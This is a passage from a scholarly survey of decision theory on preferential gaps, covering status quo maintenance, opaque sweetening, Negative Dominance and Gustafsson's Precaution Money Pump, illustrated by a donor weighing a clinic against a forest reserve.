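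One could strengthen the requirement to forbid her from changing her mind without a reason. Edward McClennen and others defended plans that bind the agent more tightly, but such plans conflict with *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. By that principle, the fact that the donor once had A, which Gustafsson calls a sunk cost, is irrelevant at step 2.

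### Mandler's status quo rule

The economist Michael Mandler started from evidence that people tend to keep what they already have. Behavioural economists usually explain this by supposing that a person's preferences change with her possessions, which amounts to treating her as several different people. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objects that this puts many claims about preferences beyond empirical test and makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves someone better or worse off. He proposes that preferences stay the same but are incomplete. Someone who can't rank a new option against what she has can then keep what she has without acting against her self-interest.

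The *status quo rule* is to keep what one has unless offered something one prefers. Suppose the donor holds the clinic and someone offers her a reserve with a health score of 3. Under the rule, she gives up the clinic only if the reserve's woodland score is above 10.5. If she holds the reserve, she gives it up for the clinic only if the reserve's woodland score is below about 6.33. Between those figures, she keeps whichever project she has. A donor who put a weight of exactly 0.5 on each end would switch at 8 in both directions. Mandler's later book, *Economics without Preferences* (2025), develops the same point about ordinary goods, where people with incomplete preferences give up a unit of one good only for a large amount of another.

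Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that an agent of this kind can choose intransitively without ending up worse off. The donor's choices show how:

- When she holds A− and the broker offers B, she keeps A−.
- When she holds B and he offers A, she keeps B.
- When she holds A and he offers A−, she keeps A.

An observer who treated every choice as a preference would conclude that she prefers A− to B, B to A, and A to A−, which looks like the professor's cycle. But the broker could exploit it only by getting her to swap A for B while she held A, and she would refuse.

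The rule also protects her in longer series of offers, as long as her strict preferences are transitive. She prefers each project she accepts to the one she gives up for it, so she never ends up with something worse than a project she held earlier. She also never ends up with something worse than a project she turned down. Suppose she turned down Y while holding X and finished with Z. Either Z is X, or she prefers Z to X. If she preferred Y to Z, she would also prefer Y to X, so she would have accepted Y.

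She keeps the clinic at step 1 of the broker's scheme. Even if she had redirected the pledge, she would refuse to go back at step 2. She only has to know what she holds now, and doesn't have to predict her later choices, stick to a plan or remember what she has turned down.

The status quo rule has an advantage over plans because it works just as well when every offer is a surprise. Peterson objected that someone who made the first swap without expecting a second offer would have no plan to follow when it came. Bradley doesn't put much weight on this objection, because it is unclear when we should demand consistency over time from people who don't know what they will be offered.

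### Where the agent starts

Under the rule, what the donor ends up with depends on what she has at the beginning. Suppose the broker offers her each of the other two projects in turn, without a fee:

| Starts with | Response to offers | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses B and A− | A |
| B | Refuses A and A− | B |
| A− | Refuses B, accepts A | A, if she hears about A before she has to stop |

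Two donors with the same values could therefore fund different projects indefinitely because one happened to start with the clinic and the other with the reserve. *Why Not Subagents?* gives a similar example, in which an agent that has either of two pizzas never trades it for the other.

This is arbitrary, but it isn't a loss by the donor's own standards, since she prefers neither result to the other. However, she also refuses swaps that would have led to something better than what she has.

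The status quo rule is a strong reply to the claim that an agent with gaps will in fact lose money to people like the broker. An agent that habitually follows the rule can keep its gaps, and these offers put no pressure on it to fill them. The rule does less to show that rationality permits gaps. The donor doesn't care which project she was holding at the start, so if she breaks the rule and accepts both swaps, her preferences don't explain what was irrational about doing so. If nothing was irrational, then the habit protects her only by luck. Mandler goes further, holding that status quo bias is an expression of rationality because it shields people from harm. *Choices without preferences* (2025) offers a related account in psychology and extends it to the sunk cost effect, the tendency to let unrecoverable costs influence later choices. If that tendency can be rational for someone with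 incomplete preferences, it is less obvious that the donor should ignore having given up A.

The rule also depends on the agent already having one of the options to keep. Suppose the donor has not yet pledged her money. She can fund the clinic today, or wait a month and then choose between the clinic and the reserve. Waiting would mean the clinic treats slightly fewer patients, so the later choice is between A− and B. If she waits and then funds the clinic, she ends up with A− when she could have had A, even though there was no broker and no swap. Her status quo is unspent money, and she prefers either project to that, so the rule allows both. The rule doesn't help Bradley's holidaymaker either, who on Tuesday doesn't yet have tickets for either holiday.

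## Gambles between incomparable outcomes, 2010 to 2025

The problems described so far all arise over at least two choices. Preferential gaps can also cause problems in a single choice, when an agent doesn't know what its options will lead to. Several principles about gambles look obvious and never conflict when preferences are complete. An agent with gaps can't satisfy all of them, which one might take as a reason not to have gaps.

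### A bonus in a sealed envelope

The standard case, known as *opaque sweetening*, comes from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). Someone has no preference between two items, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change that. A coin toss decides which item goes into which of two closed boxes, and she sees a dollar go into the right-hand box. She may take one box. The question is whether she must take the one with the dollar.

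Suppose the donor has two sealed envelopes, one naming the clinic (A) and the other the forest reserve (B). A coin toss decided which project went in the left-hand envelope and which in the right. A sponsor will add a small bonus to the project in the right-hand envelope. The bonus would raise the clinic's health score from 8 to 8.2, giving A+, or the reserve's woodland score from 8 to 8.2, giving B+.

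| Envelope | Heads | Tails | Expected score at any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | B | 5.5 |
| Right | B+ | A+ | 5.6 |

The bonus is too small to close her gaps. She has no preference between A and B+, or between B and A+.

One gamble *stochastically dominates* another if, for every outcome, it offers at least as high a chance of something at least as preferred, and for some outcome it offers a higher chance. Both envelopes give her an even chance of a clinic at least as good as A and of a reserve at least as good as B, but only the right-hand one gives her any chance of A+ or B+. If she should always prefer a gamble that stochastically dominates another, she must take the right-hand envelope. She reaches the same answer by her own method of comparing expected scores at every weight.

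But she can also reason state by state, where a state is a way the coin might have landed. If it landed heads, she is choosing between A and B+ and has no preference. If it landed tails, she is choosing between B and A+ and again has none. She is certain that she won't prefer what is in the right-hand envelope to what is in the left, so it seems odd to insist that she take the right-hand one.

If her preferences were complete, the two methods couldn't conflict. If she didn't prefer the right-hand project in either state, she would regard the left-hand project as at least as good in both, so the right-hand envelope couldn't stochastically dominate the left-hand one.

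### The case for refusing the bonus

Hare saw strong arguments on both sides but leaned towards taking the bonus. The bonus counts in favour of the right-hand envelope, and the donor knows of nothing that counts in favour of the left. Hare also compared the case with a simpler one, in which there is only one envelope, the coin has decided which project it names, and the donor can take it with or without the bonus. Clearly she should take the bonus in that case. Her chances are the same in both cases, since she faces an even gamble on A+ and B+ if she takes the bonus and on A and B if she doesn't. If only the chances matter, she must also take the bonus when there are two envelopes.

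Hare's theory, *prospectism*, permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the agent's preferences. The left-hand envelope does not have the highest expected utility on any completion, so prospectism does not permit it.

Bales and colleagues defend the opposite verdict with a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an agent to choose an option if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives. They think the single envelope is an easy case only because the bonus makes things better however the coin landed. To show this, they replace the coin with a die, so that the right-hand envelope names the clinic only on a six. The donor should still take the bonus when there is one envelope, whatever the odds, but when there are two, prospectism lets her take either. Given her scores, prospectism requires the right-hand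 envelope only when the chance that it names the clinic is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

That sensitivity arises because, when the odds are uneven, one envelope is more likely to help the clinic and the other is more likely to help the reserve, and she can't compare those outcomes. At nearly even odds, this difference almost disappears, so the bonus determines her choice.

They also argue against counting up considerations. In their example, a charity offers someone who has lost everything in a fire a choice of two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin toss decides which goes where. Heads puts the casual voucher in the left-hand box. The charity also adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to both. She vastly prefers a casual voucher plus a suit to everything else on offer. Each box gives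 her the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand box has the dollar. But she should take the left-hand box, because only it might contain the combination she wants. The example refutes a careless way of counting reasons but not stochastic dominance, since the right-hand box doesn't stochastically dominate the left.

*Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield 2014) describes a donor who could fund 50 extra meals a day for homeless people or an arts programme in a low-income school. Neither option is better, and they aren't equally good. She has to deliver the money in cash, and knows that one office is to the east and the other to the west, but not which is which. If she drives east, she can also give a lift to a man with a heavy suitcase. Schoenfield thinks the donor may still drive west, because she is certain that going east won't produce a better result.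 Schoenfield argues that the point of calculating expected value is to help people achieve things of value, and that a theory has an "expected-value fetish" if it demands a choice that is certain to bring no improvement.

Schoenfield suggests that many people feel she should go east because, in ordinary cases, they can't rule out that the two results are equally good, or that one is better, and then a small bonus does matter. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader defends stochastic dominance even for outcomes that can't be compared. The principle refers only to chances and preferences between outcomes, so people can accept it without caring about expected value for its own sake.

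### What reasoning state by state costs

Schoenfield suggests starting from *deferentialism*, another theory that Hare described but did not adopt. It lets an agent use a different completion in each state. The donor could weight health at 0.6 if the coin landed heads and at 0.4 if it landed tails. The left-hand envelope would then average 6.0 and the right-hand one 5.08, so she could take the left.

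Lederman points out in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that this freedom has bad effects elsewhere. Suppose a coin toss would raise the clinic's health score by 1.4 on heads and lower it by 1 on tails. Only health is at stake, and the toss is favourable on average. But under deferentialism, the donor could refuse it by giving the gain a weight of 0.4 and the loss a weight of 0.6, which makes the weighted loss (0.6) larger than the weighted gain (0.56). If nothing limited her weights, she could refuse a toss that offered a gain of 100 against a loss of 1.

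Lederman also has an objection to Competitiveness itself, whatever theory it belongs to. The donor's version involves two risky programmes, scored on health and then woodland:

| Programme | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky for health | (1, 6) | (11, 6) | (6, 6) |
| Risky for woodland | (6, 2) | (6, 11) | (6, 6.5) |

Each programme puts only one end at risk. If she is neutral about risk, she should value each programme at its average result, and so prefer the one that puts woodland at risk. But in each state she has a preferential gap between the two results, so Competitiveness permits her to choose the other programme. Competitiveness was meant for gambles between incomparable outcomes, but it also conflicts with the ordinary treatment of gambles on a single end.

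### Four principles and a cycle

Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, presents opaque sweetening as a proof that no theory allowing gaps can satisfy four principles:

- **Neutrality.** An agent should be indifferent between gambles that give the same chances of the same outcomes.
- **Strict dominance.** It should prefer one gamble to another if it prefers the first gamble's outcome in every state.
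- **Sensitivity to sweetening.** If it prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it should prefer X to Z.
- **Never Worse.** Rationality doesn't require it to prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which it prefers the first gamble's outcome.

Without its bonus, the right-hand envelope would yield B on heads and A on tails. By Neutrality, the donor should be indifferent between this version and the left-hand envelope. By strict dominance, she should prefer the right-hand envelope with its bonus to the same envelope without it. Sensitivity to sweetening then requires her to prefer the right-hand envelope with its bonus to the left-hand one. This conflicts with Never Worse, under which she need not have that preference.

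Most of the dispute is about Neutrality and Never Worse. Doody thinks the best reason for accepting either is also a reason for rejecting the other. Neutrality is attractive if it doesn't matter which outcomes occur in which states. People who accept Never Worse think it does matter, because it affects what the agent can know about how its options actually compare.

A stronger version of state-by-state reasoning leads to a cycle. It requires an agent to prefer a gamble whose outcome is better in some state and worse in none, counting a gap as "not worse". Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, refute it with three gambles over three equally likely states:

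| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | B | A |
| 2 | A | A+ | B |
| 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 has a better outcome than gamble 2 in state 1, and the donor has a gap between their outcomes in the other two states, so she must prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. For the same reason, she must prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. Yet all three gambles give her the same chances of the same projects.

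Bader had tried to show something similar, but Francis and Gustafsson found that his published example doesn't quite produce a cycle. Doody accepts that an agent may choose in this way, but not that she must have the corresponding preference. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Doody's reasons for the permission support the requirement equally well. Bales and colleagues rely only on Competitiveness, which creates no cycle, but they also find a stronger rule attractive, which requires an agent to choose a competitive option over one that isn't competitive. That rule would make the donor choose in a circle if she faced these gambles two at a time.

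### Full information and the coin-flip argument

One could still defend refusing the bonus by asking what the donor would want if she knew everything. She is certain that she wouldn't prefer the right-hand project once she knew how the coin had landed, so it seems reasonable for her not to prefer it now.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that people shouldn't always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information. Suppose both envelopes name the clinic, and a coin toss has decided which one gets the bonus. The donor knows that she won't be indifferent once she learns the result, but she should be indifferent now. Or suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. She knows that with full information she would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but betting can still be irrational. A defender of the argument would have to explain why a lack of preference, in particular,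 should carry over from the informed agent to the uninformed one.

They also answer Schoenfield's complaint that only final outcomes matter. They agree, but think an agent should care about what makes outcomes good as well as how it ranks them overall. For the donor, this means looking at health and woodland separately. Taking the right-hand envelope instead of the left lowers the health score by 5 on heads and raises it by 5.2 on tails, while the woodland score rises by 5.2 on heads and falls by 5 on tails. Both scores are higher on average, so she can explain her preference without mentioning an overall score.

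Their direct argument for taking the bonus uses transitivity and the *sure-thing principle*, which lets an agent ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. It also makes the weak assumption that the donor is *coin-flip indifferent* between two outcomes whenever one is at least as good as the other for every end she has. Being coin-flip indifferent means not minding which outcome goes with heads and which with tails.

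Let N be a failed project that scores (0, 0). It is worse than the clinic and the reserve for both ends, so she is coin-flip indifferent between A and N, and between B and N. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | B | N |
| Q | N | B | A |
| R | B | N | A |
| S | B | A | N |

1. P and Q differ only in that A and N have changed places. By the sure-thing principle, she can ignore state 2, so she is indifferent between them.
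2. Q and R differ only in that N and B have changed places, and R and S only in that N and A have. She is indifferent in both cases, and by transitivity she is indifferent between P and S.
3. P and S both yield N in state 3, so she can ignore that state. What remains is A and B in one order against A and B in the other, which makes her coin-flip indifferent between A and B.
4. She is therefore indifferent between the left-hand envelope and the right-hand one without its bonus. Adding the bonus makes the right-hand envelope better in both states, so by transitivity she must prefer it to the left.

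Francis and Gustafsson answer the possible objection that the assumption about coin tosses is already close to stochastic dominance. They reply that it covers only outcomes that the agent can fully compare, whereas the doubts about stochastic dominance concern outcomes that the agent can't compare fully. The conclusion is also hard to reject, because someone who accepts transitivity and the sure-thing principle but isn't coin-flip indifferent between the clinic and the reserve must also fail to be coin-flip indifferent between one of them and a project that achieves nothing. Like Lederman's two programmes, this result suggests that one can't confine state-by-state reasoning to hard comparisons, and it makes the case for taking the bonus the stronger one.

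### Negative Dominance

The donor can take the bonus and keep the gaps in her preferences, provided she gives up Competitiveness. But Lederman has found another conflict, which doesn't depend on which outcome occurs in which state.

Suppose Project D, a larger version of the park with a health centre, scores (5.4, 5.4). She could fund D, or toss a fair coin to choose between the clinic and the reserve.

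| Option | Score at *w* = 0.4 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Even gamble on A and B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| D | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The clinic scores higher than D only when the weight on health is above 0.48, and the reserve only when that weight is below 0.52, so she has a gap between D and each project. But the gamble scores higher than D at every weight, so she prefers it to D, although she doesn't prefer either of its possible outcomes to D.

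This violates a principle that Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*: an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. (A sure prospect counts as a gamble with one outcome.) Every plausible theory for complete preferences satisfies this principle. It is weaker than Competitiveness, and it allows the donor to prefer the right-hand envelope, because she prefers A+ to A.

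Lederman supports the principle by comparing two choices. In the first, A, B and D are all available, the donor has no preference among them, and maximality lets her fund D. In the second, a coin toss between A and B replaces those two options, and she must not choose D. She doesn't enjoy gambling, and in the first choice she was free to reject both of the projects that the coin might pick, so it is hard to see why she can't reject the toss.

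A donor who follows Levi's rule avoids this oddity because the rule already rules out D in the three-way choice, as it did Project C. Lederman finds this exclusion implausible too, since the rule lets the donor choose D when A is the only alternative, and when B is.

It would be easy to blame the conflict on the donor's habit of averaging scores. Lederman shows that much weaker assumptions produce it, using a character named Mira who loves marbles and matchsticks. She has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four of either at the cost of two of the other. She values each good in proportion to its quantity and is neutral about risk. Writing each change to her collection as (matchsticks, marbles), the proof runs as follows:

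1. A coin toss that wins or loses four matchsticks is worth the same to her as no change, and so is one that wins or loses four marbles.
2. By independence, a four-sided die with the results (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also worth the same as no change.
3. Improve two of the results, turning (−4, 0) into (−4, 4) and (0, −4) into (4, −4). She now prefers the die to no change.
4. Two of the results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), contain four marbles each and differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is worth (−2, 4). In the same way, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is worth (4, −2).
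5. By independence again, the improved die is worth the same as an even gamble on (−2, 4) and (4, −2). She must therefore prefer this gamble to no change, though she prefers neither of its results.

In the formal paper, Lederman proves a version of the result that also allows each extra marble or matchstick to matter less to Mira than the one before, so assuming diminishing returns is not enough to avoid it.

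### Giving up independence, Negative Dominance or gaps

Francis and Gustafsson give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a choice between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would prefer the fixed offer. She might prefer it to the gamble even if she didn't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

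The donor can defend her coin toss in the same way. It averages 5.5 on both health and woodland, while D gives 5.4 on both. At a weight of 0.4, she would gain 0.6 over D if the coin picked the reserve and lose 0.4 if it picked the clinic. At 0.6, the gain and loss are swapped. Lederman isn't satisfied by the better averages, because the donor will receive one of the two projects and not the average. Lederman wants an explanation of why she must care about a feature of the whole gamble that neither outcome has.

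This explanation is easier to give if her preferences are complete but indeterminate. At every exact weight, she then prefers the gamble and prefers at least one of the projects to D, though it is indeterminate which one. Lederman offers a similar account for cases where it is indeterminate which outcome is better. That account does not help people who think that some outcomes really are incomparable. Schoenfield doubts that indeterminacy helps with opaque sweetening either, since it would still be strange if someone definitely had to drive east when the result was not definitely better.

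The alternative is to keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. Lederman has constructed a theory that does this. In it, an agent values a gamble at its average only if the agent can compare all the possible outcomes. The theory is consistent and respects stochastic dominance, but accepting it means rejecting a step in the proof about Mira, most plausibly the last one, and Lederman sees no good explanation of why that step should fail. Theories of risk aversion also give up independence, but they usually only allow a rational person to violate it, whereas this theory would require even a risk-neutral person like Mira to do so.

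Someone who finds both options unattractive can conclude that rational preferences have no gaps. Lederman regards the puzzle as some evidence for this, but not strong evidence. If neither of two outcomes is better and they aren't equally good, it is unclear what could persuade a well-informed person to prefer one. A puzzle about gambles may also be poor evidence about outcomes, since people can dispute how to compare casino bets without doubting that two dollars are worth more than one. Lederman remains undecided between giving up independence and giving up Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson think it far from clear that rationality permits gaps, but their argument is about what an agent should do if gaps are permitted.

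The donor loses least by giving up Negative Dominance. Her preferences are incomplete because she is uncertain how to weigh two ends, and the coin toss serves both ends better on average.

The advantage is more obvious if she faces the same choice 100 times, with a separate toss each time, and adds up the scores. If she always takes the toss, there is about a 94 per cent chance that the coin will pick the clinic between 41 and 59 times, and she would then prefer the total to that of 100 parks at every weight in her range. With any other count, she would have a gap between the two totals, so in no case would she prefer the 100 parks. If she follows Negative Dominance, she may fund the park every time, and she would then probably end up with a total she likes less than the one from the tosses. But the principle never requires her to fund the park, so this loss is non-forcing, like the one in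 the broker's scheme.

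## Gustafsson's forcing money pump, 2022 to 2025

The donor can avoid every loss described so far without going against any of her preferences, because each scheme leaves her at least one harmless choice. To rule this out, Gustafsson designed a four-step scheme, the *Precaution Money Pump*, in which he argues that rationality requires a donor with gaps in her preferences to pay at the first step. He derives a principle of caution from the broker's original two-step offer, then builds the four-step scheme so that a donor who follows this principle has to pay.

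### Which swap was the mistake

If the donor makes both of the broker's original swaps, moving her pledge from the clinic (A) to the reserve (B) and then back to the worse clinic (A−), Gustafsson has to say which choice was the mistake.

Going back looks like the natural one to blame. A donor might reason by *forward induction*, which here means assuming that her own past choices were rational. Redirecting the pledge wouldn't have been rational if it was going to lead to A−, because she could have kept A. So on that assumption, she has to stay with the reserve. Gustafsson finds this implausible because A is no longer available at step 2, and the donor has no reason to care then whether her earlier choice was rational. In game theory, forward induction helps people predict other players from the moves they have already made, but the donor has nothing left to predict at step 2.

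He instead blames the decision to redirect the pledge, because that is the choice she would regret if she ended up with A−. When she redirected it she turned down A, which she prefers to A−, whereas when she went back she turned down the reserve, which she doesn't prefer to A−.

In 2016, Gustafsson held that redirecting the pledge is irrational if the donor later goes back, but fine if she stays with the reserve. Bader suggested much the same in 2019. Gustafsson now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on something that hasn't happened yet. He concludes that the donor shouldn't redirect the pledge at all, even if she would go on to fund the reserve.

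### The precaution principle

Gustafsson calls this principle Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can take X now or go on to a later choice between Y and X−, where X− is a souring of X and she prefers X to X−. If she knows all this and doesn't prefer Y to X−, she must take X now. The principle doesn't apply if she prefers Y to X−, because she would then choose Y over X−.

The derivation uses four premises:

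- **Irrationality of single sourings.** Someone who knowingly passes up X and then chooses X− has made an irrational sequence of choices. This establishes that something has gone wrong.
- **Rational decomposition.** If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in it is irrational. This moves the fault from the sequence to a single choice.
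- **Decision-tree separability.** Options the agent has already given up don't count, which clears the later choice of blame.
- **Future-choice independence.** Whether a choice, belief or preference is rational now doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. This extends the verdict to agents who never choose X−.

For the donor, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose she redirects her pledge, has a gap between A− and B, and violates no requirement of rationality.
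2. Now imagine that she goes back to the clinic at step 2, whether or not she really will. Her beliefs and preferences up to then would be just as they are, and by future-choice independence they would still be rational.
3. She would end up with A−, so her two choices together would be irrational.
4. By rational decomposition, at least one of the two would be irrational by itself.
5. By separability, it can't be the choice to go back. At that point she is choosing between two projects she can't rank, and A is irrelevant.
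6. So it would be the choice to redirect.
7. By future-choice independence, redirecting is irrational even if she will in fact stay with the reserve. This contradicts the first step.

A donor who follows the principle keeps her pledge and is safe from the broker's original scheme. But while she may accept if the broker only offers to swap the clinic for the reserve, she must refuse the same offer if he adds that she may later switch to A−, even though she could ignore that option.

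### Four offers

The principle doesn't help in every case. In a scheme Gustafsson takes from Peter Hammond's 1988 work, the donor first has to pick which of two choices she will face. One is between A− and B, and the other is between A and B−, which is reserve B with its woodland score lowered from 8 to 7.8. She may end up with A− when she could have had A, or with B− when she could have had B. Hedden's puzzle about the two holidays and the $50 has the same structure. But a broker couldn't count on making money from this scheme, since she might just as well choose B in the first case or A in the second.

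The Precaution Money Pump needs one more project, A−−, which is the clinic with its health score reduced to 7.6. The broker makes these offers, and the donor knows all of them in advance:

```
Step 1 ─┬─ take ──→  A−   (7.8, 3)
        └─ go on
           Step 2 ─┬─ take ──→  A−−  (7.6, 3)
                   └─ go on
                      Step 3 ─┬─ take ──→  B   (3, 8)
                              └─ go on
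                                 Step 4 ─┬─ keep ──→  A   (8, 3)

└─ swap ──→  B−  (3, 7.8)
```

She can keep A by refusing every offer. Her scores for the five projects are:

| Project | Score at *w* = 0.4 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (8, 3) | 5.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| A− = (7.8, 3) | 4.92 | 5.40 | 5.88 |
| A−− = (7.6, 3) | 4.84 | 5.30 | 5.76 |
| B = (3, 8) | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
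| B− = (3, 7.8) | 5.88 | 5.40 | 4.92 |

At every weight, she ranks the clinics A, A−, A−− from best to worst, and ranks B above B−. But every clinic scores below both reserves at a weight of 0.4 and above both at 0.6, so she has a gap between each clinic and each reserve.

She reasons backwards from the last offer:

- **Step 4: A or B−.** The clinic scores higher if the weight on health is above about 0.49 and lower if it is below that. She has no preference and might choose either.
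- **Step 3: B or go on.** If she goes on, she might end up with B−, which is a souring of B. The only alternative would be A, which she doesn't prefer to B−. By the precaution principle, she must take B.
- **Step 2: A−− or go on.** Going on now amounts to choosing B. A−− scores higher than B only if the weight is above about 0.52, so again she has no preference and might choose either.
- **Step 1: A− or go on.** If she goes on, she might end up with A−−, which is a souring of A−. The only alternative would be B, which she doesn't prefer to A−−. By the precaution principle, she must take A−.

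She therefore pays at once and gets a clinic with a health score of 7.8, although she could have had the same clinic at 8.

The argument depends mainly on the offer of the reserve at step 3. The principle requires her to accept it, which puts A out of reach. If she could rationally refuse it, A would still be within reach at step 1. Going on would then carry a possible gain as well as a possible loss, so caution alone wouldn't require her to pay.

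A donor who has settled on one exact weight never pays:

| Weight on health | At step 4 she would choose | At step 3 she would | She ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | B− | take B | B |
| 0.50 | A | take B or go on | A or B |
| 0.55 | A | go on | A |
| Anything from 0.4 to 0.6, unsettled | A or B− | take B | A− |

The loss can also be much larger. If small payments don't disturb the pattern of gaps, the broker can place one round of offers before another, using the later round's result in place of A in the earlier one. With the donor's scores and a fee of 0.2 a round, taken from both projects, the broker can run 19 rounds before a gap closes. She would then accept a clinic with a health score of 4.2 at the outset, when she could have had 8 by refusing every offer.

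### Trusting one's later self

Reasoning backwards in this way seems to require that the donor would choose sensibly at step 4 even if she could get there only by making a mistake. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) argue that this is implausible, because an agent who has just acted irrationally needn't trust herself to be rational afterwards.

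The worry doesn't arise if the choice that backward induction recommends at each point always ends the series. The dean's rearranged scheme is like this, because each time the professor does what she should, no further offers follow. The Precaution Money Pump is not, because at step 2 the donor may go on and face another choice. Gustafsson therefore gives a separate proof, which rules out the later steps one at a time:

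1. Suppose she could reach step 4 without making an irrational choice. She might then choose B−, so the precaution principle forbids going on at step 3. But she had to go on at step 3 to reach step 4, so she can't reach it rationally.
2. Suppose she could reach step 3 rationally. She would take B there, since going on would be irrational. At step 2 she might then take A−−, so the precaution principle forbids going on at step 1. She therefore can't reach step 3 rationally either.
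3. Suppose she could reach step 2 rationally. She would take A−− there, since going on would be irrational. But she prefers A−, which she could have had at step 1. So she can't reach step 2 rationally.

She must take A− at step 1. The proof assumes only that she stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points she can reach without making a mistake.

### The full list of assumptions

*There are no coherence theorems* stresses that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, reach their conclusions only with the help of substantive assumptions that might well be false. Gustafsson lists ten for this one:

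| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Backward induction at points the agent can reach without irrational choices | Lets her predict her later choices |
| Unexploitability | Makes it irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free |
| Preferential invulnerability | Moves the blame from the payment to the preferences that led to it |
| Possibility of the Precaution Money Pump | Ensures that someone could face these offers |
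| Weak insensitivity to souring | Says that a gap survives some small worsening of at least one option |
| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | Says that it then survives some small worsening of the other option too |
| Decision-tree separability | Makes A irrelevant once the donor has given it up |
| Irrationality of single sourings | Supports the precaution principle |
| Rational decomposition | Supports the precaution principle |
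| Future-choice independence | Supports the precaution principle |

Someone who finds the precaution principle obvious can adopt it directly and drop the last three.

Gustafsson accepts that the donor's payment at step 1 is sensible given what she expects of herself. This may make preferential invulnerability look odd, but he objects to her preferences, which prevent her from carrying out the plan of refusing every offer and so securing A.

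### Gaps that survive on one side only

The pump works only if the donor's gaps persist when either option is made slightly worse. She must have no preference between A−− and B, and none between B− and A. Gustafsson stipulates that a gap persists when at least one of the options is made worse by some amount, but he needs an argument that it also persists when the other is. He suggests that a gap reflects perplexity about how two options compare, and that if this perplexity remains when one option is made slightly worse, it should also remain when the other is.

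There may be exceptions. Suppose the donor were confident that health deserves a weight from 0.5 to 0.6. The clinic and the reserve would tie at 0.5, and the clinic would score higher at every other weight. She prefers a project only if it scores higher at every weight, so she would have a gap between the two. She would still have a gap if the clinic were slightly worse, because A− scores lower than B at 0.5 and higher at 0.6. But she would have no gap if the reserve were at all worse, because B− scores lower than A at every weight.

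This wouldn't protect her for long. The broker could start her with clinic A− instead of A, and her gap between A− and B remains after small losses on both sides. The exception also depends on how she treats ties. Under the rule that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok use, she prefers a project that sometimes scores higher and never scores lower, so she would prefer the clinic.

Some options may have no slightly worse version. Someone might be unable to compare existing with never having existed, and it is hard to see how never existing could get a little worse. Gustafsson sets such cases aside because nobody faces a decision in which never having existed is one of the outcomes. He also considers agents who care only about things that come in indivisible units, such as the smallest coin. An exploiter could charge them a small chance of losing one unit. The exploiter would then profit only some of the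 time but would still risk nothing.

For an agent who weighs several ends, then, symmetry is one of the safer assumptions.

### Rational luck

Under future-choice independence, an agent's choice can't turn out to have been rational because of what she happens to choose later. Gustafsson allows that the donor's *expectations* about her later choices can affect what she should do now, but denies that the later choices themselves can.

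This is plausible, but it shows only that the rationality of redirecting the pledge doesn't depend on whether she later stays with the reserve or goes back. Gustafsson starts from the donor who goes back, finds her first choice irrational, and extends that verdict to the donor who stays. One could just as well start from the donor who stays. She knew what she was doing, and she preferred no other available project to the one she ended up with. If redirecting the pledge was rational for her, then by future-choice independence it was also rational for the donor who goes back.

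That leaves five claims that can't all be true, and each has its critics:

| Claim | Who gives it up |
|---|---|
| It is not irrational to redirect the pledge and then fund the reserve | Gustafsson |
| Giving up A and then choosing A− is an irrational sequence | Hedden, apparently, in the case of the two holidays |
| An irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, belief or preference | Rabinowicz |
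| Only what the agent can still reach matters to her choice | Defenders of resolute choice |
| Later choices can't affect whether an earlier one was rational | Gustafsson in 2016 |

Gustafsson's choice is consistent, but the claim he gives up is at least as attractive as some he keeps. The donor who redirects her pledge and funds the reserve loses nothing by her own standards. The only complaint against her is that she could have done something else at step 2.

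### A donor who knows how she will choose

The precaution principle seems most doubtful when the agent is certain of her later choice. Suppose the donor always breaks such deadlocks in favour of woodland. She is then certain that she would stay with the reserve in the broker's original scheme. Redirecting the pledge therefore amounts to choosing B over A, but the principle still forbids it.

Gustafsson replies that the derivation assumes nothing about what she believes she will do, so its premises are no less plausible when she is certain of what she will do. He suspects that the objection's appeal comes from a different idea, that it would be irrational for her to break her own tie-breaking rule at step 2. This idea would block the derivation, but it conflicts with separability, which he defends against resolute choice on other grounds.

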